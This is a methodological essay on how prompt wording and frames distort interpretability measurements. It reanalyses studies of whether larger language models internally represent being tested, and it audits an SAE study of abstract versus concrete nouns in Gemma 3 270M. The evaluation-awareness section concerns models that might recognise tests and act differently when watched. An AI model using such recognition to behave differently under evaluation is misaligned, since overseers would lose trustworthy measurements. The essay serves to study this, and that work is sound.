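| 10 | 10 | 1 + 0.2 + 0.01 + 0.01 | 0.82 |

With one frame, 990 extra items raise the reliability by only 0.01. Nine extra frames raise it by 0.50, because only averaging over frames reduces the term σ_mf²/k.

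The researcher first estimates the variances from a crossed dataset, then puts them into the formula to compare designs. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which audits the brands that language models recommend, uses the second step to decide whether an audit needs more repetitions, more models or both. It also calculates intervals for the variances and the reliability from 2,000 resamples of the data, which is useful because small studies estimate variances poorly.

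### One concept in 36 wordings

Noël applied the theory to the claim that larger models more strongly represent that they are being tested. The study's six test wordings and six ordinary-use wordings, placed around identical tasks, gave 36 difference-of-means directions per model, one for each pairing. Noël then used each direction to separate testing prompts from deployment prompts in a different set of 400. The score was the AUROC's distance from 0.5 at the layer where that distance was greatest, so it could range from 0 to 0.5.

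The directions depended strongly on the wording. Across ten models in four families, two directions from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had an average cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs of wordings had an average cosine of 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees. Reading the last token instead of an average over tokens gave similar averages, 0.9835 and 0.3520.

About 27.3% of the variance in the directions was common to all the wordings, 39.9% was specific to the test wording, and 31.5% was specific to the ordinary-use wording. Some of the pairs of directions behind the 0.3749 cosine share one of their two wordings. The percentages imply that pairs that share neither would have a cosine of only about 0.27.

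These cosines don't apply directly to a contrast between nouns. In "X is", the noun carries the concept, and the frame cancels because it is the same on both sides. In this experiment, the task cancels and the wording carries the concept, so changing the wording is more like replacing all the abstract and concrete nouns with others. This also explains the near-perfect agreement within a pair, where one task was enough to recover almost the whole direction. In Scherbakov and colleagues' story experiment, where both sides shared a format, cosines were still 0.92 or more after the format changed.

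The wording also changed the relationship between score and model size. The main comparison used four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The three examples below differ only in their ordinary-use wording and share the same test wording, a statement to the model that human supervisors are watching a trial.

| Ordinary-use wording | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
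|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent midway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model serving requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Assistant in a private chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

The correlation was positive for 21 of the 36 pairs and negative for 15, ranging from −0.988 to +0.939. A researcher who tested only one pair could have reported that the representation grows with size, shrinks with size or is unrelated to it, depending on the pair.

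Correlations over four points can easily be extreme by chance. In the last row, the negative correlation comes almost entirely from the smallest model. Noël therefore split the 400 scoring prompts in half 20 times and fitted the relationship with model size separately on each half. The slopes from the two halves correlated at 0.776, or 0.874 after a standard adjustment for the halved sample. So the slopes differ mostly because of the wording, not because of which prompts were in the test.

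The same 36 pairs gave correlations from −0.622 to +0.999 in six Qwen3 models and from −0.843 to +0.995 in four OLMo-2 models. The correlation was positive for 67% of the pairs in Qwen3 and 83% in OLMo-2. The sign was therefore not arbitrary in these families, but a single pair could still give a negative correlation.

### The model's share of the variance

Differences between the Qwen2.5 models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. The reliability of one wording pair with one block of test prompts was 0.018. Unlimited test prompts would raise it to only 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. Extra prompts help so little because the interaction between model and wording was 13.4 times as large as the one between model and test prompts.

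Ranking the models shows the same problem without requiring a variance model. Kendall's W measures how well several rankings agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. W was 0.066 across the 36 pairs, compared with a median of 0.740 in simulated studies where the models really differed. The smallest model ranked first for 11 pairs and the largest for 14.

A method can have low reliability on one set of models because those models hardly differ, and it may do better on another set. Averaged over the wordings, the four models' scores spanned only 0.023. The model share was 3.2% for Qwen3 and 13.1% for OLMo-2, so the 0.8% applies to only one family.

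Choices in the code also affected the results. Noël wrote 12 versions of the analysis, all consistent with the published descriptions. They differed in which layers and tokens they included, whether they cut long prompts and how they encoded line endings. In an analysis with version as a facet, version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single component.

### Problems with the test prompts

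Averaging over wordings cannot correct a biased test set. The prompts labelled as testing were synthetic multiple-choice questions about a model's situation, while those labelled as deployment were requests from real users. A classifier that used only how often each word appeared separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.595 for length alone. Words such as "choice" and "would" indicated testing, while "write" and "message" indicated deployment.

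Noël also measured the score of a content-free direction. The published method subtracts activations for two opposite answers to each of 204 questions, then averages the differences. Noël chose the order of subtraction randomly for each question, which keeps the rest of the method and the text but removes any consistent meaning from the direction. Across four models and two prompt formats, the resulting scores were 70% to 116% of the published ones, and higher in two of the eight cases.

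A meaningless direction can score this well because the two kinds of test prompt differ in so many directions that almost any vector captures some of the difference. The score also treats an AUROC of 0.4 as equal to 0.6 and uses the best layer, so deviations above or below 0.5 raise it.

One model's published score was at least two standard deviations above the content-free average in one prompt format. Two other models reached that threshold in the other format, and no model reached it in both. The models may still represent being tested, but these scores are weak evidence that they do.

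### The two published studies

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and reported that probe scores rise with model size according to a power law. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites this finding as a reason to expect that models will continue to recognise tests.

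Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 models and found no such law. In Gemma 2, the AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.660 at 9 billion and 0.586 at 27 billion. In Qwen 2.5, it rose to 0.792 at 3 billion, dropped to 0.690 at 7 billion and partly recovered in the larger models. The best-scoring layer also moved from near the end of the network in small models to near the beginning in large ones.

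The scaling result from Chaudhary and colleagues held after the one correction that Noël could apply. A model with more layers has more chances to produce a high score by luck, so using the best layer's score can favour large models. Noël estimated this chance score for each model and subtracted it. For the median model, the chance score was 30% of the published score. But it barely rose with model size, so subtracting it only reduced the correlation between score and size from +0.600 to +0.561.

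This correction doesn't test whether the result depends on the frame. It leaves the original contrast prompts and the biased test set in place, and the content-free control would have required running all 15 models again. Chaudhary and colleagues themselves found that one 20-billion-parameter model scored substantially higher with its default chat template than with two alternatives. Two of the released score files also appear to have their layers and items swapped, and the sign of a published relationship depends on which arrangement is correct. Noël doesn't say which study the files come from.

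The evidence for the layer result is weaker. When Noël resampled the items, the best layer moved across 26% of the network in the median model and up to 83% in one. The top-scoring layers had such similar scores that small changes in the data changed which one ranked first. The shift Manek reported may be real, but the position of the best layer is too uncertain to establish it.

Noël attributes the studies' disagreement about size to wording, noting that both published correlations fall within the range from the 36 pairs. This is weak evidence because that range covers almost every possible correlation. Both studies reportedly built their directions from 203 synthetic pairs, apparently the same ones, following Nguyen and colleagues' method. It is therefore at least as plausible that differences in the models, the prompt formatting or the code explain the disagreement. The experiment does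 show that neither study could have established a general relationship with size from one set of contrast prompts.

Noël's study has important limits. It is a preprint by a single author, who also wrote the wordings, and its main variance estimates come from four models in one family. The broad pattern recurred in Qwen3 and OLMo-2, but the effect sizes differed.

*Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (2026) provides independent evidence for the general point. Its probes predicted labels for a model's behaviour from activations, with accuracies of 0.73 to 0.83 on framings they had not been trained on. These accuracies were lower than in the standard test, so the signal only partly carried over. Classifiers based on word frequencies reached 0.89 to 0.94.

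### Where "nine frames" comes from

Noël estimates that a comparison needs about nine wordings to reach a reliability of 0.80, a conventional target. The calculation assumes that the true scores of the four Qwen2.5 models span a range of 0.102, as their published scores do. This is more than four times the range of 0.023 that remained after averaging over the 36 pairs.

Other assumptions give very different answers:

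- With the variance that Noël measured in Qwen2.5, no number of wordings is enough. The reliability levels off at 0.541, because the interaction between model and test prompts is already too large. More test prompts would then be needed as well.
- An analysis that treats the test and ordinary-use wordings as separate facets needs 56 test wordings.
- The variances measured in OLMo-2 give ten wordings.
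- Adding a family of very small models to the comparison gives five. Noël rejects this figure because the family differs from the others in size, which makes the models easier to tell apart without making the measurement better.

The formula shows why the answer varies so much. Keep the earlier variances and ten items, but change the interaction between object and frame.

| Object-by-frame variance | Frames needed for 0.80 |
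|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 |
| 8 | 34 |

The nine in the middle row depends on the numbers chosen for the example. Sometimes the interaction is small. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compared three ways of prompting models and reported that the prompt, including its interaction with the model, contributed little variance compared with other sources. A study like that needs few prompts, while one with a large interaction may need dozens.

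Frames that share wording also provide less evidence than the same number of independent frames. The 36 pairs contain only 12 separate wordings. Treating the pairs as independent gave a reliability of 0.629 for the full design, but accounting for the shared wordings reduced it to 0.257. Similarly, if a researcher combines five openings with four endings, the resulting 20 frames are not independent because they share openings and endings.

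### Comparing concepts instead of models

In a study of concepts in one model, the concept is the object of measurement. Suppose each concept has n words, such as synonyms, and every word appears in k frames. The reliability of a score for comparing the concepts is

G(k,n) = σ_c² / (σ_c² + σ_cf²/k + σ_w²/n + σ_wf²/(kn)).

Here σ_c² is the variance among concepts and σ_cf² is the interaction between concept and frame. The variance among words for the same concept is σ_w², and σ_wf² is the interaction between those words and the frames. If each concept has only one word, the researcher cannot separate the concept from the word, and the formula reduces to

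G(k) = σ_c² / (σ_c² + σ_cf²/k).

These are the concept effect b_c and the interaction e_cf of the additive model. In the earlier example where the frame dominated, the average squared lengths were 8 for the frame effects, 1 for the concept effects and 1 for the interactions. Reliability in that example is 0.50 with one frame and 0.80 with four. The formula does not include the large frame effects.

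For difference-of-means directions there is a shortcut. The researcher computes one direction per frame and takes the average cosine r between directions from different frames. If the interactions in different frames are unrelated and equally long, a reliability of 0.80 requires

k ≥ 4(1 − r)/r.

An average cosine of 0.5 requires four frames, and an average of 0.2 requires 16. One frame is enough at 0.924, the lower of the two cosines calculated for Scherbakov and colleagues' formats. A high cosine shows only that the direction is stable across frames, and a confound in the nouns can also produce a stable direction.

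A claim about abstract and concrete nouns as groups needs a different calculation, because the aim is to estimate one difference and not to rank the nouns. With n nouns on each side and k frames, the variance of the estimated difference is

σ_g²/k + 2σ_c²/n + 2σ_cf²/(kn),

where σ_g² is the variance of the group difference between frames, and the other two variances now describe nouns within a group. Suppose σ_g² is 1, σ_c² is 4 and σ_cf² is 2.

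| Nouns per side | Frames | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1.26 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.43 |

Going from one frame to ten reduces error more than adding 980 nouns per side. With ten frames, though, the 20 nouns cause most of the remaining error, so the next improvement should come from adding more nouns.

A researcher who doesn't know these variances can estimate them in a pilot with five or six different kinds of frame before choosing the size of the main study. Estimates from so few frames are rough, so it is safer to plan for an interaction larger than the pilot estimate.

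### What to report

A study should report the result for every frame, including those where the contrast failed. An average AUROC of 0.86 could mean that all ten frames scored about 0.86, or that nine scored 0.91 and one scored 0.45. In the second case, the average hides a low score that suggests a problem with that frame or a limit on the claim.

The study should also report the spread between frames and a confidence interval that accounts for it. Suppose a contrast measures 4, 5, 1, 6 and 4 in five frames. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 1.87, so the standard error is 0.84 and a 95% interval runs from about 1.7 to 6.3. An interval calculated from hundreds of nouns in one of these frames could be much narrower, but it would apply only to that frame.

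The five-frame interval still treats the nouns as fixed. To include both sources of uncertainty, the researcher can use a bootstrap:

1. Draw frames at random from the study's frames, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set.
2. Draw abstract nouns in the same way, then concrete nouns.
3. Repeat the whole analysis on the selected combinations, including the choice of layer.
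4. Do this a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Each draw must take a whole frame or a whole noun. Drawing individual prompts would treat 1,000 prompts from ten frames as 1,000 independent observations and make the interval too narrow. If frames share an opening or an ending, the researcher should draw those parts instead.

The bootstrap is unreliable with very few frames. Resampling three frames can produce only ten different selections, and none of them contains a frame unlike the original three. With only three frames, it is better to report each result and limit the claim to those frames.

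## A worked audit: abstract and concrete nouns in Gemma 3 270M

One independent researcher has studied the contrast between abstract and concrete nouns three times, changing the prompts each time. The studies are small, and the researcher is open about their limits. The write-ups contain enough detail to test each conclusion and design a better study.

### From "Immigration is" to longer frames

Chat models tend to hedge on political topics. In *Does GPT-2 represent controversy?*, the researcher first asked whether a model without chat training already represents such topics differently. The study used 20 "X is" prompts in four groups of five: politically controversial topics such as socialism, morally controversial ones such as cloning, neutral abstract nouns and neutral concrete nouns.

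The raw cosines were too high to use, so the researcher subtracted the average last-token activation over the prompts. With a single frame, this is the per-frame correction described earlier. At GPT-2's last layer, the corrected activations seemed to form groups, but the groups separated abstract and social topics from concrete and physical ones and did not track controversy.

The correction was sound, but the evidence for the new grouping is thin. The researcher noticed it only after looking at the data, and there are over 500,000 ways to divide 20 prompts into two groups, so some division will usually look meaningful. The list was also unbalanced if three of the four groups count as abstract, with 15 abstract nouns and five concrete ones. The effect of this imbalance can be illustrated with the same components as in the baseline-word example (1 or −1 for abstractness, and length 2 for each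 noun's own part). After subtracting the list's average, two concrete nouns have a cosine of 0.34 and two abstract nouns only 0.01. With ten nouns of each kind, both cosines would be 0.17. The concrete nouns could therefore look like a tight cluster mainly because there were fewer of them.

The researcher next studied Gemma 3 270M, a compact model that Lacombe and Kenealy presented in *Introducing Gemma 3 270M* in August 2025. The researcher used the version without instruction tuning and analysed it with SAEs to see which features made up the difference.

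The researcher also changed the prompts, judging that the final "is" had led the model to treat every prompt as the start of a definition, which made "Immigration is" and "Limestone is" too alike. The new prompts included "A nuance of the debate over immigration policy is" and "One of the molecules that makes up limestone is". These two match in length (nine words) and last token, but the frames now differed by category, and the two share only the words "of", "the" and "is".

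A shared frame can hide a contrast in raw cosines, but switching to different frames introduced the opposite problem, because they can create a false one. The switch also wasn't needed to correct high cosines, since subtracting the average had already done that in GPT-2.

### Features that match the frames' own words

At layer 15, the abstract and concrete prompts had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.102. The abstract prompts activated features labelled "qualification" and "problems", while the concrete prompts activated features labelled "composition" and "geology". The researcher interpreted the first pair as reasoning operations and the second as physical subject matter.

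The frames offer a simpler explanation for most of the four labels. A nuance is a kind of qualification, debates are usually about problems, and "the molecules that makes up" is a phrase about composition. Only "geology" clearly fits the nouns better than it fits the frames. The likely next words also differ, since "One of the molecules that makes up limestone is" is likely to be followed by the name of a substance, and the abstract frame by a point in an argument. Features at the final "is" could therefore differ even if both frames contained the same noun.

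The overlap shrank through the network. The two sides shared nearly half their features at layer 5 and were already mostly separate by layer 9. The researcher concluded that the model builds the distinction between abstract and concrete step by step. But different frames would produce the same pattern, because the early activation at "is" mostly reflects that word and later layers add information from the rest of the prompt.

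The study also compared five contrasts. Social versus nonsocial had a Jaccard similarity of 0.083, close to the 0.102 for abstract versus concrete, while positive versus negative and animate versus inanimate scored 0.28 to 0.29. The researcher called abstract versus concrete a "privileged" contrast, though not the only one. This ranking could instead reflect how much the frames differed between the two sides of each contrast. The features also overlapped very little between contrasts, which the researcher took as evidence that the contrasts are independent in the model. But little overlap would also be expected if each contrast had its own frames.

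The researcher recognised the problem and asked whether the separation came from "large lexical gaps" in the prompts. A reader suggested trying other frames, bare words, and sentences from real text, and the follow-up tested all three.

### The same nouns in five frames

The follow-up placed each of the same ten abstract and ten concrete items in five frames, giving 100 prompts. One was the original frame, whose wording differed by category. The other four used the same wording for both categories: "X is", "Describe X:", "Tell me about X" and "The concept of X". The bare-word test used each item alone, and the last test used about 280 Wikipedia sentences containing the items.

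| Prompts | Token read | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Original frames, different for each category | "is" | 0.059 |
| Four generic frames | "is", the colon or the noun | about 0.17 to 0.24 |
| Bare words | The noun | 0.154 |
| Wikipedia sentences | The noun | 0.325 |

The average over all five frames was 0.169, so the four generic frames averaged about 0.20. The researcher concluded that the original frames had amplified the separation but not created it. The first half of this conclusion is well supported, because the overlap more than tripled while the nouns stayed the same.

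The number of active features is further evidence of the frame's influence. The ten abstract prompts activated 90 different features in the original frame and 244 to 288 in the generic ones. McDougall and colleagues trained the SAEs for this layer to have an average of 10, 50 or 150 active features per token, and the researcher doesn't say which version they used. If it was the 50-feature version, the ten prompts produced about 500 activations in each frame, so each feature was active on average on five or six prompts in the original frame and about two in the generic ones. Most of what the original frame activated was therefore common to many abstract nouns, as expected if the features came from "A nuance of the debate over".

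The original frames scored 0.102 in the earlier study but 0.059 in the follow-up, with the same 20 items. The follow-up gives the concrete frame as "One of the components of limestone is", while the earlier example had "molecules" instead of "components". The researcher doesn't explain the lower score. If this small change of wording caused it, the measure is very sensitive to the frame.

The generic frames, such as "The concept of X", also suit abstract nouns better. "Censorship is" reads naturally, but "Volcano is" does not, because concrete items such as "volcano" and "bridge" are count nouns, which need an article in the singular. If the researcher added no articles, several concrete prompts were odd in every generic frame, and any feature that responds to the oddness would look like a stable concrete feature.

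### How low is a Jaccard similarity of 0.20?

The second half of the researcher's conclusion, that a real separation remains in the generic frames, depends on what score two similar groups of nouns would get. The researcher reports no within-category comparison, such as five concrete nouns against the other five, and instead compares the score in the generic frames with the 0.28 to 0.29 scores of the weaker contrasts. Those scores came from other words, probably in other frames, so they are not a baseline for the abstract-concrete contrast.

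The baseline matters because Jaccard similarity depends on how many prompts the researcher pools. The study seems to count a feature as active on one side if any of that side's prompts activates it. Suppose 20 features respond to the frame and are active on every prompt, and another 1,000 each have a 3% chance of being active on each prompt, abstract or concrete. Each prompt then activates 50 features on average, and the categories do not differ.

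| Prompts pooled on each side | Features active on each side | Expected Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 161 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 283 | 0.19 |
| 140 | 1,006 | 0.97 |

With ten prompts per side, this example gives about the same number of active features and Jaccard similarity as the follow-up. The result for the generic frames is therefore compatible with no contrast.

The measured Jaccard similarity of 0.20 is also compatible with a strong contrast. If there were instead 330 features, each active on about 15% of prompts, ten prompts would still activate about 266 features per side, but the expected similarity without a contrast would be 0.68, far above the measured value. The published counts can't distinguish these cases, but a within-category split could if every comparison used five nouns per side.

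Jaccard similarity has the further weakness of treating features as either on or off. McDougall and colleagues explain that each feature in these SAEs has its own learned threshold, and the SAE sets any value below it to zero. A slight change in the activation can therefore switch a feature on or off, and a feature just above its threshold counts as much as the strongest one on the prompt.

### Are concrete concepts more stable?

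The researcher called a feature biased if its average activation was at least twice as high on one side as on the other and reached at least 50. A feature was stable if it had this bias in at least four of the five frames.

| | Stable features | Biased in all five frames |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 57 | 33 |
| Abstract | 18 | 4 |

The researcher suggested that physical things have fairly fixed properties, so the model represents them in much the same way in any sentence, while abstract ideas depend more on context.

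The stability across frames is partly genuine, because any four of the five frames include at least two that end in "is" or a colon, and a stable feature must have kept its bias in those. The other two frames, "Tell me about X" and "The concept of X", end with the noun, so features for a particular word could easily appear in both.

However, a feature can be stable because of a single noun. Suppose a feature has an activation of 500 for "blood" and 0 for the other nine concrete nouns. Its average is 50, so it counts as biased towards the concrete side, and because "blood" appears in every frame, the feature may well be stable. One of the stable concrete features is labelled "blood", and others have labels such as "astronomy", "mineralogy" and "woodwork/architecture", which could each come from one or two nouns. The counts of 57 and 18 may therefore mostly measure how many distinctive features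 the individual nouns have. To test this, the researcher could remove one noun at a time and count only the features that stay biased.

The choice of words in the lists could have a similar effect. "Limestone", "granite" and "volcano" all relate to geology, so they can activate the same features and raise the concrete list's averages, while the abstract items range from censorship to bioethics.

The researcher looked up the stable features' labels and judged that about 30% of the concrete ones were accidental. One had the label "the letter m", which the researcher attributed to the number of concrete words containing an m. That explanation may be wrong, since the abstract noun "immigration" has two m's. The label could also be wrong.

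As the researcher notes, applying the 30% to both sides leaves about 40 concrete features and 12 or 13 abstract ones. This counts every feature with a plausible label as genuine, but a feature for "blood" would pass without being evidence about concreteness. The abstract features for AI and technology and for gender and culture are also doubtful. The researcher names "problems" among the features that survived the change of frame, but not "qualification" or "composition", which most closely match the original frames' wording.

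### Bare words

The Jaccard similarity for bare words was 0.154, slightly lower than in the generic frames. The researcher concluded that the separation does not depend on the sentence around the noun. The result shows that a low score doesn't require a frame, but two arbitrary lists of ten words might also produce a low score.

The features give some reason to suspect this. The correlation between a feature's bias for bare words and its bias in full prompts was only 0.211, so one accounts for about 4% of the variance in the other. The researcher concluded that abstractness belongs to the category as a whole and has no fixed set of features. But if the separation uses different features each time, the simpler explanation is that any two word lists differ in some features.

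Ten of the 20 items split into more than one token. Their features had a correlation of 0.384 between the two conditions, compared with 0.080 for the single-token items. The researcher attributed this difference to ambiguity, because single-token items such as "justice", "bridge" and "trunk" have several meanings, while multi-token items such as "bioethics" and "limestone" are more specific. This is plausible, since a sentence can show which sense of "trunk" applies. But across these two groups of ten, the number of tokens and the number of senses vary together. Testing single-token words with one common meaning would separate the two effects.

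### Wikipedia sentences

In the Wikipedia test, the Jaccard similarity rose to 0.325. The researcher argued that the contrast was still present because the score was well below 0.5, but 0.5 has no special meaning for this measure. The score is also higher than the 0.28 to 0.29 that had marked a weak contrast in the earlier study.

The change in score is hard to interpret because two other things changed along with the sentences. The researcher read the activation at the noun instead of the last token, and used about 140 sentences per side. These sentences repeat the same ten items about 14 times each, and the noun probably determines many of the features at its own position, so the effective number of separate texts is somewhere between ten and 140. A score of 0.325 would be low for 140 unrelated prompts, since pooling that many in the example above would raise the similarity to 0.97 without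 any contrast.

The bootstrap interval for the 0.325 runs from 0.264 to 0.315, so it doesn't contain the estimate. The researcher attributes this to resampling, which repeats some sentences and omits others. On average, a resample of 140 sentences contains about 89 different ones. Fewer different sentences activate fewer features, and the Jaccard similarity changes with the size of the pool.

The researcher left the bias uncorrected because it did not change the conclusions. But the same bias probably affects the other intervals. A resample of ten prompts contains six or seven different ones on average, which in the example lowers the expected similarity from 0.19 to 0.15. So the finding that no interval for the five frames came near 0.28 is weaker evidence than it seems.

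The researcher's strongest result was that all 75 stable features were also active in the Wikipedia sentences. This was an easy test, because the sentences contained the same nouns that had activated the features before. Common features could also have passed by chance. Neuronpedia, a website that displays SAE features, lists one from an SAE of this width and layer that is active on 6.187% of tokens, though the researcher doesn't name it. If such a feature fired at random, it would have about a 1 in 58 million chance of being inactive on all 280 nouns. Even a feature active on 1% of tokens would have a 94% chance of being active on at least one.

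A feature counts towards the 100% if it appears in a Wikipedia sentence, even if it no longer favours the same side. A "concrete" feature could be equally active on both sides, or more active on the abstract one. The researcher acknowledges that they had not checked the direction, which would only require comparing each feature's average activation on the two sides.

### A proposed redesign

The following specification proposes a new study, which has no results yet. The study needs 800 short prompts, which a model with 270 million parameters can process quickly.

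| Part of the study | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Nouns | 40 abstract and 40 concrete mass nouns, half of each related to people |
| Matching | Same number of tokens; similar frequency, spelling and number of senses |
| Frames | Ten frames of several grammatical kinds, each with every noun |
| Read-out | The last token at layer 15, which must belong to the frame |
| Raw activations | Subtract each frame's average over all 80 nouns |
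| SAE features | Run the SAE on uncorrected activations, then ignore features active for every noun in the frame |
| Main measure | Average Jaccard similarity within categories minus the average between them |
| Controls | Within-category splits, shuffled noun labels, a character classifier, held-out nouns and frames |

All the earlier studies mixed abstractness with social subject matter. The proposed word list separates them by filling four cells:

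| | Related to people | Not related to people |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | honesty, grief, patience | gravity, symmetry, entropy |
| Concrete | blood, sweat, clothing | granite, copper, sand |

The researcher should measure the difference between abstract and concrete nouns separately in each column. If the difference appears only among nouns related to people, a claim about abstractness in general would be too broad. Using mass nouns avoids ungrammatical prompts such as "Volcano is". Gemma's tokenizer splits "Limestone" into two tokens, so the word could be included only if its partners were also two tokens long.

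Suitable frames include "X is", "Tell me about X.", "Describe X:", "She read about X yesterday" and "The article about X was". The full stop in "Tell me about X." keeps the noun from being the last token. The other five frames should use different grammatical patterns, and reviewers should check all ten with every noun. Six frames can then be used for the analysis and four for testing, with a quarter of the nouns in each cell also held out.

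The main measure compares individual prompts, which avoids the problem of pool size. Within each frame, the researcher computes the Jaccard similarity for every pair of nouns, then averages separately over the 1,560 same-category pairs and the 1,600 cross-category pairs. If the categories don't differ, the two averages should be about equal, however many nouns there are. A permutation test on the nouns then shows how large a difference to expect by chance.

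A feature should count as evidence of abstractness only if its bias toward abstract or concrete nouns stays the same in held-out frames and with held-out nouns, and does not depend on a single noun. The same requirement would make the Wikipedia test much more informative. The researcher could also repeat the analysis with the SAEs of other widths and sparsity levels that McDougall and colleagues released for the same layer.

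The proposed numbers of nouns and frames are a starting point. With the illustrative variances from the previous section, the standard error of the group difference is 1.04 for the follow-up's ten items per side and five frames, and 0.56 for the proposed design. A pilot with five or six frames would show whether ten frames are enough.

### The swap test

A much smaller experiment would show how much of the original result came from the frames. The researcher would put the concrete nouns into the abstract frame and the abstract nouns into the concrete one, which adds 20 prompts to the original 20. This proposal is also untested.

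| | Immigration policy | Limestone |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract frame | A: "A nuance of the debate over immigration policy is" | B: "A nuance of the debate over limestone is" |
| Concrete frame | C: "One of the components of immigration policy is" | D: "One of the components of limestone is" |

The concrete frame uses "components" because immigration policy can have components but not molecules. "The debate over limestone" is a little strange, though it could refer to a dispute about a quarry.

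Let A, B, C and D also stand for a score in each cell, such as a feature's activation or the position along a difference-of-means direction. The noun and frame effects are

N = (A + C − B − D)/2 and F = (A + B − C − D)/2.

The original study compared A with D, and A − D equals N + F, so the study could not separate the noun effect (N) from the frame effect (F). The swapped prompts give C − B, which equals N − F. For example, if the original difference is 8 and the swapped one is −6, then N is 1 and F is 7, so the frames account for 7 of the original 8.

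If A is 4 and D is −4, so that high scores mean "abstract", the main outcomes are as follows.

| Limestone in the abstract frame (B) | Immigration policy in the concrete frame (C) | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 4 | The score follows the noun, so the original contrast did not come from the frames |
| 4 | −4 | The score follows the frame, and the nouns contribute nothing |
| 0 | 0 | Noun and frame contribute equally |
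| 4 | 4 | The score depends on the pairing, perhaps because both swapped prompts are odd |

Oddness that raises B and C equally cancels in both formulas, so N and F alone would not reveal the last outcome. The interaction (A + D − B − C)/2 would, because it is zero in the first three rows and −4 in the last. If only "the debate over limestone" is odd, half of the effect is added to F and half is subtracted from N. The researcher should therefore run the test with all 20 items and check whether the result depends on the oddest ones.

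The test also gives predictions for the labelled features. If "qualification" and "composition" come from the frames, "qualification" should be active for limestone in the abstract frame, and "composition" should be active for immigration policy in the concrete one. "Geology" should be active for limestone in both. If the score depends on the noun rather than the frame, the frames don't explain it, but the letter m, the number of tokens or the subject matter still could.

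The researcher's next step is to ablate the stable features by setting them to zero while the model runs. The researcher would count it as causal evidence if removing concrete features made the model continue concrete prompts as though they were abstract. However, removing a "composition" feature could change how the model continues "One of the components of limestone is" only because the feature represents the word "components". The ablation should therefore also use the swapped prompts, and compare the effect with that of removing equally active features chosen at random. If removing "composition" disrupts the answer for immigration policy as much as for limestone, the feature does affect the output, but the effect comes from the frame rather than the noun.
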